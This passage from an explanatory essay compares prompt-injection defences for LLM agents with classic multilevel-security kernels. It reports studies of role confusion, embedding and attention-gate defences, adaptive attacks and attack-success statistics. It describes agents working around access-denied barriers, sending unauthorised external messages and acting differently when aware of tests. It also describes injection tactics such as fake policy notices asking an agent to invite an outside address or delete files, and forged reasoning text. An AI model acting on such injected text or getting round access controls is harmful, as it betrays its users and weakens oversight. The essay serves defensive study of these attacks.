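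After that, the marker and the message go through the same process. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes all the embeddings through dozens of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's numbers using those of earlier tokens. The updated numbers are the model's hidden states. The word "forward" in the stranger's email starts with the same embedding as "forward" in the employee's request, so the model has to infer any difference in authority from the surrounding text, including a marker that may be thousands of tokens away. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that only a few tokens carry this information, and they expect the signal to fade in long inputs.

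The model can also use the wording of a passage to infer who is speaking. Wording is a good guide to role in most of its training conversations, where users ask questions and tools return data, but an outsider can choose wording that imitates another role.

### Reading roles from inside the model

A model that obeys a stranger might have mistaken the stranger for the user, or it might have recognised the tool output and obeyed it anyway. Its answers alone can't show which. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the difference in the hidden states, using what they call role probes. They built the probes as follows:

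1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, none of it from conversations with a chatbot.
2. They made five copies of each, with different role tags: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer to the user, and tool output.
3. They ran the copies through the model and recorded the hidden state of every token in the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the role from a single hidden state.

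For a hidden state h, the classifier gives role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ),

where training sets the weights w and the constants b, and the sum runs over all the roles. A probe trained on real conversations could have learned to spot reasoning by its typical phrases. Here, the same words appear under every tag, so they cannot help the classifier. It has to find whatever trace the tag leaves on the tokens that follow it. Ye and colleagues also added random filler text so that the classifier couldn't use a passage's position as a clue.

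The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning, while the user's messages scored 3% and the model's answers 5%. The probes therefore worked on real dialogue, even though their training had included none. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. They then put the whole conversation inside user tags. The reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, so the tags made practically no difference.

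A larger test is closer to the email agent's situation. Ye and colleagues put the full text of 200 conversations inside tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. In four open models, the messages that people had written still scored 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output.

A probe's scores for the roles must add up to 100%, so it can't register that a passage both sounds like the user and carries a tool tag. The scores show that wording moves the model's internal state in much the same direction as a tag does, and moves it further, but they don't prove that the real tag leaves no trace. The models probed were also fairly small, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and outsiders can't run such tests on closed commercial models.

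### Confusion and attack success

The scores predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models, from gpt-oss-20b to GPT-5, on harmful requests. Bare requests and standard jailbreaks worked at most 4% of the time. When the researchers added text that resembled the model's private reasoning and gave reasons to comply, the success rate rose to 17–52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the others. Absurd arguments worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%), which suggests that the models did not evaluate the argument as they would a user's.

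Rewording the added text to remove the style of reasoning but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the probes' score for how much the text resembled the model's own reasoning also fell, from 79% for the imitation to 29% for the reworded version. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%.

The researchers found the same pattern with an agent. They asked it to summarise web pages, each with a hidden request to send a secret file to an outside server. The request was always the same, but the text around it varied, which changed how strongly the request registered as coming from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores on this measure and 70% in the group with the highest. The surrounding text could have affected compliance in other ways. However, the score still predicted success among attempts that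 all claimed to come from the user, so it measures more than the claim itself.

These results support the prediction from the older systems. Even if the email agent's harness attaches the right role to the stranger's message every time and nobody forges a marker, the model may still process his text much as it would the employee's own words.

### Shortcuts learned in training

Training on an instruction hierarchy is meant to teach a model to use the tags, but the model may instead learn to resist suspicious sentences wherever they appear. If every suspicious sentence in the training data is in a low-ranking message, the model can score well this way without using the tags.

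Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 trained with data modelled on OpenAI's 2024 recipe. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. The researchers then added a sentence cancelling the restriction, either to the user's message, where it should have no effect, or to the system message, whose author is entitled to cancel it. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before this training, the figures were 100% and 74%, so the training made the model less sensitive to who was speaking.

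To study role learning without attacks in the training data, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. Each had a task in the system message and a user message that could be read as either data or a request. For instance, the task might be to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user message might be "What if humans could live forever?" The model should output "Hypothetical" rather than give a philosophical answer.

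The trained model resisted many attacks, but when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output hardly changed. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, regardless of which message they were in. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped a great deal. On one set of attempts to extract the system message, the model resisted 96%, up from 33%.

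The improved model had learned another shortcut of treating the text nearest the beginning as the system's instruction. In one test, the system message asked the model to check for a password, and the model ignored the user's attack every time. Putting a few harmless sentences, such as general advice to be truthful, before the password task reduced its accuracy to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the task reduced accuracy much less. Blank tokens had a similar effect to the harmless sentences, and so did changing only the position numbers the model uses to track word order. Ye and colleagues later found with their probes that text registered less as system text the further it was from the start, and that inserting system tags made no difference.

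A developer could therefore unknowingly weaken the rule about outside addresses by starting the system message with a paragraph about the company and putting the rule after it.

Wang and colleagues could have added training examples against this shortcut too, but they expected other shortcuts to appear. Strengthening the role markers barely helped. Changing the position numbers worked better. They left a gap of 256 or 512 between the last system token and the first user token, so that every token carried some sign of its role. With the original training data, this raised resistance to the extraction attempts from 33% to 62%, but resistance to attempts to hijack the password task rose only from 33% to 37%. All of these tests used fixed collections of attacks.

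### Putting the label into the embeddings

A more direct remedy is to give the model a separate input for the label. Wu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name instructional segment embedding (ISE). The application tags each token with a level h: system, user, data or the model's own output. The model learns one extra embedding for each level and adds it to the token's usual embedding:

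input(x, h) = E_token(x) + E_level(h).

The stranger's "forward" now starts out different from the employee's. The stranger cannot alter the second term, because it depends on where the application got the text, not on what the text contains. This partly restores the old separation between a file's label and its contents.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on ordinary instruction data and tested it with prompt injections. With ISE, the model resisted 66.4% of them, compared with 50.6% for a version that had only special markers. When the training data included attacks, both versions resisted nearly all attacks of the kind they had seen, but the ISE version did better on attacks placed elsewhere in the text (90.3% compared with 82.9%).

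They also ran two kinds of adaptive attack on models based on Llama-3-8B. In the first, GPT-4o repeatedly refined its injections. ISE raised the share of injections that failed from 39.9% to 57.2% with one set of training data, and from 65.4% to 69.7% with the strongest set. In the second, jailbreaks optimised to get past the safety rules almost always succeeded, and models with ISE gave safe responses in only 2% to 4% of cases. A better label would do little to stop these jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and the text is already labelled "user".

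The source of a token's level matters as much as what the network does with it. Bolliger and Jäger's five-level model also uses ISE, but the software works out each token's level by reading the markers in the input. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), which extends ISE with a second set of learned embeddings, likewise takes its levels from the chat format. If a stranger could get a working marker into his email, the software would give every token after it the embeddings for the level he forged.

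Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, replaced the added embedding with a rotation. Their method leaves instruction embeddings unchanged and rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and changes each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The rotation is fixed, so the method adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to use it. The researchers trained several models on ordinary instruction data that contained no attacks.

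Zverev and colleagues measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction either among the instructions, where the model should follow it, or in the data, where it should not. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points over models with markers alone, while ISE brought no consistent gain. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injections in text and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. To check that the rotation was responsible, they repeated the test without rotating the embeddings of the planted instructions, and the model followed those instructions almost twice as often.

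The main tests of ASIDE used fixed attacks on single exchanges. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tried ASIDE on a newer model in agent tasks. Although their team included three of ASIDE's authors, the model largely lost the ability to call tools and completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents. An agent that completes so few tasks is of little use, even if it is safe from prompt injection.

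*Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a newer method that keeps the model's own weights frozen and adds annotations that an operator can switch on or off for each request. On the separation test, the overlay closed 96% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, compared with 48% for ASIDE. On 165 attacks from a prompt injection game, the overlay reduced the success rate from 50.9% to 8.5%.

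### Making the label act in every layer

ISE and ASIDE add the label once, at the network's input, and training determines how later layers use it. Two methods from autumn 2026 apply the label wherever the model uses attention.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, divide text into four "rings", after the privilege rings of operating systems. Besides a learned embedding for each ring, they add a term to the score that determines how much attention token i pays to token j:

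score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The first part is the usual measure of how relevant the tokens are to each other. It uses q and k, two lists of numbers that the model computes from the hidden states, and their length, d. The second part depends only on the tokens' rings. It starts strongly negative when the user's or the model's own text attends to untrusted text, and training then adjusts it. The researchers report attack success near zero on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and robustness even to attacks optimised with full access to the model's weights.

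However, the training data makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because only the planted instruction is labelled untrusted, while the document around it has the same label as the user's text. An email program does not know in advance which sentence is the attack, so it would have to mark a stranger's whole message as untrusted. A model that pays very little attention to the message may then summarise it badly.

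*Heads of Security*, by Shilov and colleagues, proposes a more selective method. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which do different jobs. The method gives each head its own learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the weight the head gives to trusted text, untrusted text and role markers. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the employee's request and the stranger's paragraph. If the gate for the request is 1 and the gate for the paragraph is 0.1, the paragraph's share of the head's attention falls from a half to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. A head that helps the model follow instructions can thus give the paragraph little or no weight while another head still uses it. A 70-billion-parameter model needs only 46,080 of these gates, and its original weights don't change.

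Using the same training data for both, the researchers compared the gates with SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to prefer the user's instruction over an injected one. They also used reinforcement learning to train attacker models to write successful injections. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on a set of agent tasks.

| Model | Fixed attacks | Strongest trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
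| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with gates | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no added defence | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with gates | 0% | 1% |

GPT-OSS-20B would have scored perfectly against the fixed attacks with no added defence, which is good reason to be cautious about results based only on fixed attacks. The gates held up far better than SecAlign, although 10% may be an underestimate because the attacker trained directly against the gates had few successes to learn from. The attacks that worked best came from training against SecAlign.

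An attacker with the model's weights can still get past the gates. Shilov and colleagues eventually broke half of the test cases with an attack that an AI system had refined specifically against the gates. This took about three times as much computation as breaking the unprotected model. With the gates, Llama's performance held up on most agent tests, but on one of them the share of tasks it completed fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. In a test with emails, GPT-OSS-20B told the user about 3% of injections, down from 11%. If an agent ignores the stranger's paragraph without mentioning it, the invoices are safe, but the employee doesn't know that somebody tried to steal them.

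Shilov and colleagues also ran Ye and colleagues' role probes on GPT-OSS-20B. Without the gates, the model did not reliably represent tool output as tool output. With the gates, it did this much better, and it represented injected instructions less as user text. The gates reduced both role confusion and prompt injection, which supports the link between them.

### A label the model may ignore

The newer methods come close to giving a model labels that outsiders cannot write. The experiments with ISE and ASIDE show that such labels aren't enough, because the model can have a correct label and make little use of it.

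Zverev and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell instructions from data in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. With either ISE or ASIDE, the classifier was always right at the first layer. By the later layers, it did only about as well with ISE as with markers alone, while ASIDE's advantage lasted better. The signal from ASIDE was equally available to the model on two of the injection benchmarks, but the model made good use of it on only one. ASIDE lowered the attack success rate from 13.6% to 4.1% on that benchmark, and from 43.3% to 41.3% on the other.

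Wu and colleagues deliberately gave their ISE models a wrong label, marking the data that contained the injections as user text. For the model with the most basic training, resistance to a simple attack fell from 82.2% to 76.4%. The version without ISE scored 64.4%, so most of the benefit remained despite the wrong label. In a multilevel system, changing a label from untrusted to trusted changes the decision completely, because the kernel's decision depends only on the labels.

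Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no ordinary model can offer a guarantee. Part of their argument concerns how well anyone could recover the source of a text from a model's internal state. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of states. It is 0 when they have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, for example, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 5% of the time.

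An ordinary model gives identical words identical embeddings, whoever wrote them, so overlap is certain at that stage. Pant and colleagues only assume that hidden states in later layers also overlap, and the perfect accuracy of a classifier on ASIDE's first layer suggests that a redesigned network can avoid this, at least in early layers. The rest of their argument is harder to counter. Attention mixes untrusted text into the same computation that decides whether to call a tool, and a finite amount of training cannot establish that the model will respond correctly to every possible rewording of an attack. They argue that extra embeddings do not change this. A guarantee would need a barrier that training cannot weaken, such as a fixed block on attention to untrusted text, separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, or a decision made by code outside the model.

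A complete block on attention would recreate the Biba model's ban on reading down and its main drawback, since the email agent could no longer read the mail. The learned gates are a compromise that applies the label in every layer, whatever the stranger writes, but they have to let some of his text through for the agent to be useful.

None of these methods can correct a label that was wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that every labelling scheme relies on whoever assigns the first label, and that most treat the user's input as trusted. Suppose the stranger sends his paragraph to the employee's phone, and she pastes it into the chat and asks the agent to handle it. The application correctly records that the text came from the user, so every token of the stranger's text enters the network labelled with her privilege level. The Orange Book required somebody to specify the security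 level of data from an unlabelled tape, but a chat window has no such step for pasted text.

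## Trained obedience compared with a reference monitor

A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. In the email agent, the trained ranking takes the place of a reference monitor in determining how much effect the stranger's request has. The ranking meets the first two requirements only weakly and does not meet the third.

### Checking every decision

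A program on a multilevel system can reach a file only through the kernel. A trained ranking is also hard to bypass, since the stranger's email passes through the same weights as all the model's other input. However, the model has no fixed step that compares the stranger's rank with the employee's. It must first detect a conflict between their instructions, and an attacker can word the email to hide that conflict.

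*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that worked on an agent in a company's Slack workspace. According to the planted text, which posed as an access-policy notice, the agent had to complete a routine validation before it could do what the user had asked, and the first step was to invite someone with a Gmail address to the workspace. The notice presented the attacker's request as a step in the user's task and never told the agent to disregard the user. The stranger could likewise write that his mail system accepts replies only after it has received the three latest invoices. The developer's rule would still forbid sending them, but the agent would have to apply that rule to what looked like part of the employee's task.

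A kernel also refuses access to a file even when the program can't finish its work without it. Training rewards a model both for finishing its work and for respecting limits, and these can conflict even when nobody is attacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which models doing simulated office tasks ran into a barrier, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and the tests left out the safeguards present in normal use.

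Another of OpenAI's tests used a rule similar to the email developer's. The agent had a written policy on when to get the user's approval, for instance before sending certain messages, and the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. The rate of unauthorised external communication was 8.4% with Sol and 1.4% with Astra. That is a large improvement, but it falls short of a reference monitor, which must check every access.

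### Tampering without touching the weights

Text written by a stranger cannot change the weights of a deployed model, so in a literal sense the mechanism is tamper-proof. But that text is part of the input the model uses to decide which instructions to follow, whereas an MLS kernel never uses a file's contents to decide whether to allow access.

Text can shift the decision through role confusion, in which a model attributes a passage to whoever it sounds like. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an early version of the company's automated attacker discovered attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning. These attacks worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. After further training, they worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

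Giving the judgement to a second model does not remove the problem. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that screen text for injections, and their attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. One successful message was worded as a new company policy requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. It reads like a routine office rule, and a detector strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of legitimate mail. The kernel's strength therefore came both from being separate from the programs it checked and from never having to interpret anything an attacker had written.

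### Verifying a decision made from text

The central comparison in an MLS kernel is small enough to check exhaustively. With four levels and ten codewords, there are 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 possible labels and about 16.8 million ordered pairs, and a computer can quickly try them all. Builders also had to show that every access went through the comparison. This was much harder, but the code was finite and people could read it.

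An email of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, could be any of 10⁵⁰⁰ messages. How the model treats it depends on billions of weights that no one can read as a set of rules. There is also no precise statement of the right answer to verify the model against, because whether a sentence counts as an instruction may depend on what the user has asked for.

Developers have to rely on testing, which supports a narrower conclusion. If a model resists all of n attacks drawn at random from some collection, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that collection is below about 3/n, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. For 3,000 attacks, that bound is about 0.1%. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the collection, and an attacker can try other kinds.

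The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, which was not a concern when evaluating a kernel that compares labels. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Investigators looked inside the model during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect. These were general audits of behaviour, so the figure doesn't show that injection tests are misleading.

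### Penetrate and patch

The demand for verification came from a discouraging experience with testing. Multics was a time-sharing system from MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric, whose designers had taken security more seriously than most. The US Air Force wanted to use it at the Pentagon to handle Secret and Top Secret work on the same system. Paul Karger and Roger Schell attacked Multics to see whether it was secure enough for this, and published their findings in 1974.

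Karger and Schell found ways into Multics through both the hardware and the software. A test program that ran for 1,100 hours turned up a processor fault that let a program skip an access check. In the software, programmers had made the system faster by moving a privileged routine to where ordinary programs could reach it, but had not allowed for callers who misused it. Karger and Schell also planted a trap door, a hidden way in for later use. They judged Multics much more secure than other systems of its time but not secure enough to face hostile users, and recommended rebuilding it around a small kernel.

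Other test teams, known as tiger teams, had similar success with other manufacturers' systems. The manufacturer would patch the holes a team had reported, and the next team would find new ones. Specialists came to call this "penetrate and patch", and saw no reason it would ever end. Nobody knew how many holes were left after a patch, and an attacker needed only one. A team that found nothing might just not have been good enough. Schell and others concluded that security had to come from a kernel small enough to reason about, with a proof that it enforced the policy.

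### What the kernels left open

A proof covers only the property that somebody has written down. In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, spent eight hours writing a virus for a Unix machine and hid it in a program for displaying directories. In each of five trials he gained full control of the system within an hour. In July 1984 he tried the idea on a Univac computer that enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules, and the virus spread from a lower security level to a higher one.

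Cohen's virus did not need to break either of Bell and LaPadula's rules to spread upward. A Secret user may run an Unclassified program, and if that program is infected, the virus runs at Secret and may write to other Secret programs. Code from the lowest level can then alter the user's work, although the virus would still need some hidden route to send secrets back down. A flawless kernel would have permitted every step, because the rules protect secrecy and Cohen had attacked integrity.

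The Internet worm of 1988 was a similar case on a larger scale. It spread through bugs in network programs, such as the mail server, and by guessing passwords. The network security researcher Steven Bellovin has pointed out that it did not have to defeat the operating system's protection. It ran with the rights of ordinary programs and users, and those were enough to disable thousands of machines. A verified kernel would have kept enforcing its policy while the worm spread.

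The builders of the older systems could state one property exactly and give strong reasons to believe it held, but a comparison with trained separation shouldn't assume that those systems were secure. A company that trains a model to rank instructions hopes to cover much more, including attacks that nobody has described, but it can't give the same kind of reason to believe it will succeed at any of this.

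### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

Researchers studying prompt injection have repeated much of the tiger teams' experience in a few years. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against injections and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

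The attacks were adaptive. The automated ones ran a loop like that of the attacker in IH-Challenge, using several search methods, including reinforcement learning and a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the mutations. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand in a competition held for the study. The table shows results for six of the defences against injections.

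| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
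| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

StruQ and MetaSecAlign matter most here because they train models to separate instructions from data. MetaSecAlign's reported failure rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive search raised it to 96% in the same setting. The messages that succeeded against StruQ often pretended to come from the system. One claimed that the software handling the output expected a validation word on the first line, and gave the word the attacker wanted the model to output.

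On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded on all of them. Like the critics of penetrate and patch, Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a good evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

The study doesn't measure how often commercial products fail, and its attackers had a lot of computing power. It used different tests for different defences, so the figures in the table don't rank them. Most of the trained defences were trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, adversarial training produced real robustness only when it generated new attacks against the model during training. OpenAI now trains its models in much the same way.

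### More attacks, weaker agent

Training on successful attacks can go wrong in a way that the tiger teams would have recognised. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as sources of training data. Each tool attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of them and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

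The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. The most successful kind worked on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and on 27.5% against the other copy.

Zorz (2026) opens the news report *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* by saying that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. This is correct as a comparison between the two retrained copies of the model, but it does not mean that training made the model weaker than before. The experiment also did not vary the number of attacks from a single tool, so the quality of the two collections may matter more than their size.

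The test was also small. As Zorz points out, one agent was hijacked on 19 tasks and the other on 11, out of 40 that the researchers chose because simple attacks already worked on them. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and another training method, making four comparisons in all. The agent trained on PISmith's data was weaker in three of them, but outside the main result the gaps were only one or two tasks.

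Their explanation is still plausible. An attack tool is rewarded for succeeding, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, the reward does little to push it towards another. Both tools include a bonus for variety, but the bonus depends on surface features of the text. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could earn the bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick is, in effect, patched against only that trick.

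He and colleagues built an attacker that earns a further reward for new methods:

r = s × (1 − ES).

Here s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. ES, the explainability score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the methods already in the collection account for the new attack. To calculate it, one language model describes how each attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm reduces the descriptions to a short list of basic methods, and another model grades how fully those methods explain the new attack. A reworded version of an old attack therefore receives almost no credit.

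Agents trained on the more varied attacks followed fewer than 0.5% of ready-made injections on AgentDojo. Attackers that revised their messages over about 250 attempts per task still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots, depending on the model.

As with IH-Challenge, the training risked making the model overcautious. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate correct behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. Their own method avoided this drop, and the Qwen model completed slightly more ordinary tasks after training than before.

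### The figures for current models

OpenAI applied the same idea with far more computing power. It trained GPT-Red, a model built only to attack, against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red was rewarded for successful injections, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting them and finishing their tasks. On a set of scenarios from an earlier competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. This reverses the result of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, in which people did better than automated attackers.

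OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models, and the failure rates fell quickly:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, from summer 2026, failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest test of direct injections as its best model from four months earlier. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the system or developer.
- GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.99% of direct injections.
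- Against indirect injections, which arrive in web pages, emails and other outside content, resistance rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra.

The last of these is the most relevant to the email agent. Failures fell about 18-fold in one generation, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

In an outside test, the security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks, selected from its public competitions earlier in the year, on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. It estimated an 8.5% chance for Astra and a 27.0% chance for Sol that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed. If Astra failed independently on 0.21% of attempts, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 0.031). The two tests use different attacks and scenarios, so they don't contradict each other, but the measured failure rate clearly depends on who supplies the attacks.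 Gray Swan's attacks also predate Astra, so nobody had refined them against it.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds a caution that applies to all these percentages. They measure how often attempts succeed in test environments, not the probability that a real product will be breached. That probability also depends on how often people attack the product, how skilled they are and what the agent can do.

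### One attempt and a hundred

Repeated attempts made attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model from November 2025, much more likely to succeed. In tests by Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. Its rivals did worse, some with rates as high as 92%.

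If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, regardless of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ.

This gives 38.2% for ten attempts, not far from the observed figure, but 99.2% for a hundred. The observed rate for a hundred was much lower, so the failures must have clustered. Attacks succeeded fairly easily in some scenarios and failed in others however often the attacker tried.

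A simple model fits all three figures, in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Observed | Every scenario alike (4.7% per attempt) | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Three numbers aren't enough to establish that this is the true pattern. The scenarios may span a range of difficulty, and some that withstood a hundred attempts might fail within a thousand. Narisetty and colleagues, who take the figures to describe coding agents, write of a failure probability that "climbs toward certainty under repetition". In the data, that probability reaches 63% for the average scenario, and it is unclear whether it would rise much further.

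The clustering makes a single success rate, such as 4.7%, hard for a firm to apply to its own email agent. In the simple model, the agent would stop either all malicious messages or about 92 or 93 of every 100, depending on whether its combination of tools, instructions and mail belongs to the vulnerable group. The firm doesn't know which case it is in, and the average of about 95 describes neither. If the agent is in the vulnerable group, a stranger who sends a hundred messages is almost certain to succeed at least once (1 − 0.925¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9996).

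Limiting the number of attempts helps less when an attacker can practise elsewhere. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. Once GPT-Red had found attacks that worked on the copy, it used them on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The live system's owner would have seen little of the earlier trial and error. To be useful, a report of attack success rates therefore has to give the number of attempts, the kind of attacker and the spread across scenarios, as well as the average.

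### No guarantee, but fewer failures

Training is still useful. At the success rates in OpenAI's own tests, 377 of ten thousand malicious emails would succeed against an agent running on Sol, and 21 against one running on Astra. Neither figure is a forecast, but that is a great deal of harm avoided. Attackers also have limited time, and many will give up or choose an easier target.

The comparison with penetrate and patch is also weak in one respect, because a patch to Multics fixed one hole, whereas training can improve a model's response to attacks it has never seen, as it did for the retrained GPT-5-Mini. Some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra used attacker models that had played no part in its training, and Astra did better than earlier models in these tests too. If such gains continue, each round of attack and repair will leave fewer weaknesses for the next attacker to find, which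 the critics of patching in the 1970s had no reason to expect. But OpenAI also reports that, as it scaled up this training, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models.

OpenAI does not present training as sufficient. It describes GPT-Red as working alongside human testers, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring. The Astra system card warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Narisetty and colleagues quote the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

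Narisetty and colleagues agree with Pant and colleagues that defences inside the model give no guarantee, but they explicitly reject the stronger claim that such defences always fail. The figures support both points. Astra's 99.99% on direct injections does not rule out a future message that works every time. In more than a third of the cases in the Opus 4.5 tests, an attacker failed on all hundred attempts.

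## Exceptions, relabelling and hand-offs between components

No office could work if its reference monitor let information flow in only one direction. Secrets go out of date, field commanders need versions of reports they aren't cleared to read in full, and people with Top Secret clearances have to answer ordinary mail. Multilevel systems therefore always had ways to change a label or exempt a program from the rules, and leaks were concentrated at these exceptions. An agent that reads strangers' mail and acts for its user constantly needs similar exceptions.

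### System Z and changing labels

Bell and LaPadula defined a system as secure at a given moment if no process is reading up or writing down. They also proved the Basic Security Theorem, which states roughly that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and each operation leads to another secure state. John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory disagreed with some people who saw this theorem as a reason to prefer Bell and LaPadula's model to others. His paper *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed that the same theorem holds for obviously insecure models. The theorem only establishes that whatever property a model defines as security carries over from one state to the next.

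McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, then gave an example called System Z. It starts in a secure state and has only one kind of operation. When a process asks for any access to any file, the system lowers every process and every file to the lowest level and grants the request. From then on,

label(p) = label(f) = lowest, for every process p and file f.

With only one level left, nobody can read up or write down. Anyone can read what was Top Secret a moment earlier, yet the system has never been in a state that is insecure under the model's definition. McLean concluded that a definition of security must also restrict how a system moves between states.

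The simplest fix is to forbid label changes, a principle known as tranquility. McLean replied that the published model didn't include this principle, and that one of its example rules for Multics violated it. He thought a model with no label changes would be too restrictive to be practical.

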